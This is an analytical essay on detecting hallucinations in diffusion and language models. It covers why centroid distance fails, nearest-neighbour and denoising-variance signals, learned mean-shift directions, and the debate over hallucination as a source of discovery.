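In their simplest experiment, they trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster. They then drew 100 million samples from the model. A small share fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data.

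Centroid distance handles these samples badly. The centroid is at 2, so a false sample at 1.5 scores 0.5, while real data at 1 and 3 score 1. The score therefore rates an impossible output as less novel than two thirds of the real data. As a detector of false samples, it has an AUC of about 0.33, because a false sample outscores a real one only when the real one comes from the middle cluster. Flagging low scores instead would raise the AUC to 0.67, but it would flag the real samples at 2 first.

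This isn't a peculiarity of the example. Suppose an output lies on the straight line between two real items $x$ and $y$, a fraction of the way from one to the other. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert \theta x + (1-\theta) y - \mu \rVert \;\le\; \theta \lVert x-\mu\rVert + (1-\theta)\lVert y-\mu\rVert \;\le\; \max\big(\lVert x-\mu\rVert, \lVert y-\mu\rVert\big)$$

for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. An output between two real items can never be further from the centroid than both of them. The same holds for Mahalanobis distance and for any other choice of $\mu$.

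These errors don't always score low. Aithal and colleagues also used 25 clusters in a square grid, and again the false samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. If the clusters are one unit apart and the grid is centred on the origin, a false sample at $(0.5, 0)$ scores lower than 24 of the 25 cluster centres, while one at $(2, 1.5)$ scores higher than 21 of them. The score depends on which gap the sample falls in, and there are gaps throughout the grid.

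Nearest-neighbour distance detects false samples much better. In the three-cluster example, a false sample at 1.5 is several tenths away from the closest training item, while almost every real item has another very close to it.

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the direction in which the density of the data rises fastest. Near 1.5, that direction flips abruptly from toward 1 to toward 2. The neural network learns a smooth version of this jump, so it moves some samples too little and they end up between 1 and 2. When Aithal and colleagues used the exact directions instead of the learned ones, the false samples disappeared. They became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and greater distance between the clusters.

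Images showed a similar pattern. In one training set, each picture contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, with each shape present or absent at random. About 5% of the generated pictures contained two copies of the same shape. Inside the network, pictures with two squares fell between groups of valid pictures. Aithal and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which can distort distances, so the evidence is weaker than for the clusters of numbers. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some images of hands with six to eight fingers. These images were not blurred and were good apart from the number of fingers.

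### How far from the data errors occur

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the explanation by making the learned directions smoother, either by restricting the network or by giving it less data. Both produced more false samples. They also proved a lower bound on how often a model generates a point at distance $\delta$ from the nearest dense region of data:

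$$p_\theta(x) \ge C\exp\!\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right),$$

where $S$ limits how strongly the model pushes samples toward the data, $L$ limits how quickly that push changes from place to place, and $C$ is the model's lowest density at the edge of the dense region. A smooth model has a small $L$, so the bound falls more slowly and more false samples must appear.

Bhosale and colleagues conclude that hallucinations become less likely with distance. The experiments with wider gaps support this, but the formula doesn't prove it, because the true density can stay high while its lower bound falls. However, $\delta$ is the distance to the nearest dense region, not to the centroid, and mistakes just outside the data can have almost any centroid distance.

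Their method for sharpening the learned directions reduced hallucinations by up to about 25%. To check that it didn't just make the model copy its training data, they divided outputs into three groups. Outputs in regions of negligible data density count as hallucinated. Of the rest, those within a set distance of a training item count as memorised, and all others as generalised. The generalised group comes close to useful novelty, because it contains new items that could have come from the real data.

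Sorting outputs this way requires knowing which items the real data could contain. Bhosale and colleagues built a collection of 190,000 chess images partly for this reason, since chess has at least $10^{44}$ valid configurations and simple rules can check each output. Almost every valid configuration is missing from the collection, so novelty alone is not a sign of error. Nobody has such rules for paintings or research ideas.

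Aithal and colleagues found a different sign of error in the denoising steps that produce the output. At each step, a diffusion model predicts what the finished item will look like. In the last steps, this prediction settles for real-looking samples but keeps changing for false ones. Filtering by the variance of the prediction removed 95% of the false samples in the three-cluster experiment and kept 98% of the others. On about 130 labelled pictures of hands, it removed 80% of the false samples and kept 81% of the others. This is far from reliable, but the method detects errors that centroid distance would rank among the ordinary outputs.

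### Geometric signals in language models

*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) tests a theory that predicts some errors lie too close to the centre. The theory distinguishes three types of error. In "center-drift", a prompt with little content makes the model's output collapse toward the average of the embeddings. In "wrong-well" errors, the model settles on a coherent but inappropriate topic. In a "coverage gap", the prompt combines ideas that never occurred together in training.

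Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type, such as "It is" for center-drift, "She picked up the bat and" for the wrong well, and a string of obscure technical terms for the coverage gap. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times. The measurements included each token vector's similarity to the centres of clusters in the vocabulary and its length, which is its distance from the origin, not from the training centroid.

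The predicted difference between center-drift and wrong-well errors didn't appear. No measure separated them in more than 3 of the 20 runs. In the space of input embeddings, where each token has one fixed vector, about 71% of tokens fell into the center-drift zone after both center-drift and wrong-well prompts, and 65% did after coverage-gap prompts. The zone is therefore nearly useless for diagnosing errors.

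The tokens that followed coverage-gap prompts had longer input embeddings in all 20 runs, probably because these prompts led to rarer words, whose vectors tend to be longer. Their hidden states in the last layer were shorter in 19 of the 20 runs, although this difference was statistically significant in only four. Someone measuring distance from the origin would therefore have rated these continuations as more unusual in the input embedding space and less unusual in the last layer.

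The test is limited because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and Korun grouped the outputs by prompt rather than by the errors they contained. The prompt "It is" can lead to a true sentence, and choosing the baseball sense of "bat" is not a mistake. The two types may have failed to separate partly because the prompts did not reliably produce the intended errors.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, controlled the errors more tightly. They took questions with numerical answers from arithmetic, history and counting, and wrote correct responses and responses with specific faults. Llama 3.1-8B, a language model, then read these texts while the researchers recorded its internal activity. They compared three statistics:

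- The hidden score is the logarithm of the volume spanned by the tokens' hidden vectors, divided by the number of tokens.
- Matrix entropy measures how evenly those vectors spread over different directions. It uses the same entropy formula as the image method of Farnia and colleagues, but for the tokens of one response instead of a set of outputs.
- The attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

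The table gives their AUCs for the most severe version of each fault, with all three subjects mixed:

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedged answer ("probably") | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeated, contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

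The statistics detected irrelevant answers well but wrong answers poorly, and wrong answers are what people usually mean by hallucination. Matrix entropy detected contradictory answers perfectly, while the hidden score was almost perfectly backwards on them. This is probably because these responses repeat the same sentence, and repeated text produces similar vectors, which span little volume.

The hidden score detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.92 in arithmetic, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. When Yeats and colleagues mixed the subjects, the AUC was only 0.57, because the score's typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. To fix this, they compared each response with six copies of itself in which the answer was off by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, instead of with all the other responses. On mixed subjects, this raised the AUC for the smallest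 errors from 0.56 to 0.96.

Centroid distance has the same problem with subject matter as the three statistics, although none of them is a distance from a centre. A correct answer about an obscure subject could easily lie further from the centroid than a false one about a common subject. The remedy is harder to transfer because it works for numerical answers, and nobody knows what the equivalent of adding 2 would be for a short story.

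### Why a learned direction differs from a distance

One geometric signal does detect false statements well. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three language models texts labelled as factual or hallucinated, from three datasets, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. They averaged the vectors of the factual texts to get $\mu_0$ and those of the hallucinated texts to get $\mu_1$. The difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the mean shift, and a new text's score is its position along that direction,

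$$s(z) = \delta \cdot z .$$

This single number had an average AUC of 0.834. A regularised logistic regression, which chooses its own weighting of all the coordinates, reached 0.952.

Although $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are centroids, the score is very different from a distance. Suppose the factual texts cluster around $(-1,0)$ and the hallucinated ones around $(1,0)$, with equally many of each. The overall centroid is the origin, and both groups are at distance 1 from it, so centroid distance can't separate them. Position along the horizontal axis can, because it also shows which side of the centroid a text is on.

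Distance from the factual centroid separates hallucinated texts from factual ones surprisingly poorly when there are many dimensions. Lee and colleagues found that the averages of the two groups differed by 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations along $\delta$. If the groups differ by 1.4 along $\delta$ only, and both have Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,000 directions, then position along $\delta$ has an AUC of about 0.84, close to the measured value. But the squared distance from the factual centroid averages 4,000 for factual texts and 4,002 for hallucinated ones, with a standard deviation of about 89, so its AUC is only 0.51. This is an extreme case, because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. But even with 40 equal directions, the AUC would be only about 0.56.

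When Lee and colleagues removed the direction $\delta$ from the vectors, the AUC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the mean shift is necessary for detection. But the result is close to a mathematical certainty for logistic regression, because the best fit gives every coordinate a weight of zero once the two groups have the same average. The experiment therefore can't rule out other differences that a distance might detect, such as hallucinated texts being more spread out. The finding that logistic regression matched or beat twelve alternative designs is better evidence for a simple signal.

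Computing the learned direction $\delta$ requires examples that someone has labelled as factual or hallucinated, whereas centroid distance needs no labels. The directions for different datasets were orthogonal, so a direction learned from one kind of error may give no information about another. The models were also reading texts from existing datasets, not writing their own. Lee and colleagues chose this design to isolate the geometry, and they limit their conclusions to this setting.

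### Hallucination as discovery

All these detectors treat departure from the data as a fault. An ICML 2026 position paper, *Position: Reframing Hallucination*, argues that this is a mistake when the goal is discovery. Benchmarks usually compare an output with a stored answer, so they count every departure from established knowledge as an error. The paper argues that trying to reduce such departures above all else suppresses the exploration that innovation requires.

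The argument is strongest where established knowledge was wrong. For decades, chemists generally believed that noble gases form no compounds. A benchmark written before Neil Bartlett made a xenon compound in 1962 would have marked a proposal for one as a hallucination. An answer key can't reward a discovery that its writers hadn't made, and a model trained to match the key would learn not to propose one.

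As a remedy, the paper distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. Type I is factually inconsistent noise, while Type II is "factually novel but structurally coherent". The paper describes Type II as following a geodesic, or shortest path, through latent space that looks like an error only when projected onto what is already known. It proposes evaluating outputs with an "exploratory signal-to-noise ratio" that balances novelty against structural plausibility. It also reports experiments in which discovery peaks at an intermediate level of instability.

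In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang (2025) presents a benchmark that separates "intelligent" from "defective" hallucinations and treats the intelligent ones as a source of creativity. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) cites a finding by Yuan and Färber that hallucinations can improve language models' performance on drug discovery tasks. Its subtitle, *Realizable Non-Realistic Propositions*, suggests a useful distinction between things that don't exist yet and claims that are false. A proposed molecule isn't false just because nobody has made it yet, so calling it a hallucination may be a category mistake. But if a model makes a false statement about an existing molecule, no later experiment will make that statement true.

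Coherent output can still be false. A fabricated reference with a believable author, title and journal is novel and plausible, because it matches no existing paper and has the right structure, but it is worthless. The images of six-fingered hands raise the same problem, since they were clear pictures with one impossible feature. A measure of plausibility has to test for the specific thing that could be wrong, and measuring general coherence doesn't do that.

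The appeal to geodesics has a similar weakness. Under straight-line distance, the false samples between clusters lie on the shortest path between real items. A geodesic that avoids regions without data would bend around some of these gaps, but any path out of a cluster isolated on every side has to cross one. A short path also does not guarantee a gradual change in the output. *Geometric Decoupling* reports that in latent diffusion models, small changes to a latent can cause abrupt changes in meaning.

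If novelty rises and plausibility falls as instability increases, a score that multiplies the two will often peak at a moderate level of instability, whether or not any of the outputs are true. The reported peak would be much better evidence if someone had tested the outputs independently, for example by making the proposed compounds.

Galitsky (2026), in *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, relies more on checking ideas. The method uses abduction (reasoning from an observation to the explanation that would best account for it) and explicit constraints to find and repair flawed explanations. Galitsky reports that this identified hallucinations better and produced more inventions that were both feasible and non-trivial. Galitsky concludes, much as the position paper does, that developers should govern hallucinations instead of trying to eliminate them. But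 under Galitsky's method, a hallucinated idea has to pass a test of its reasoning, however different it is from earlier ideas.
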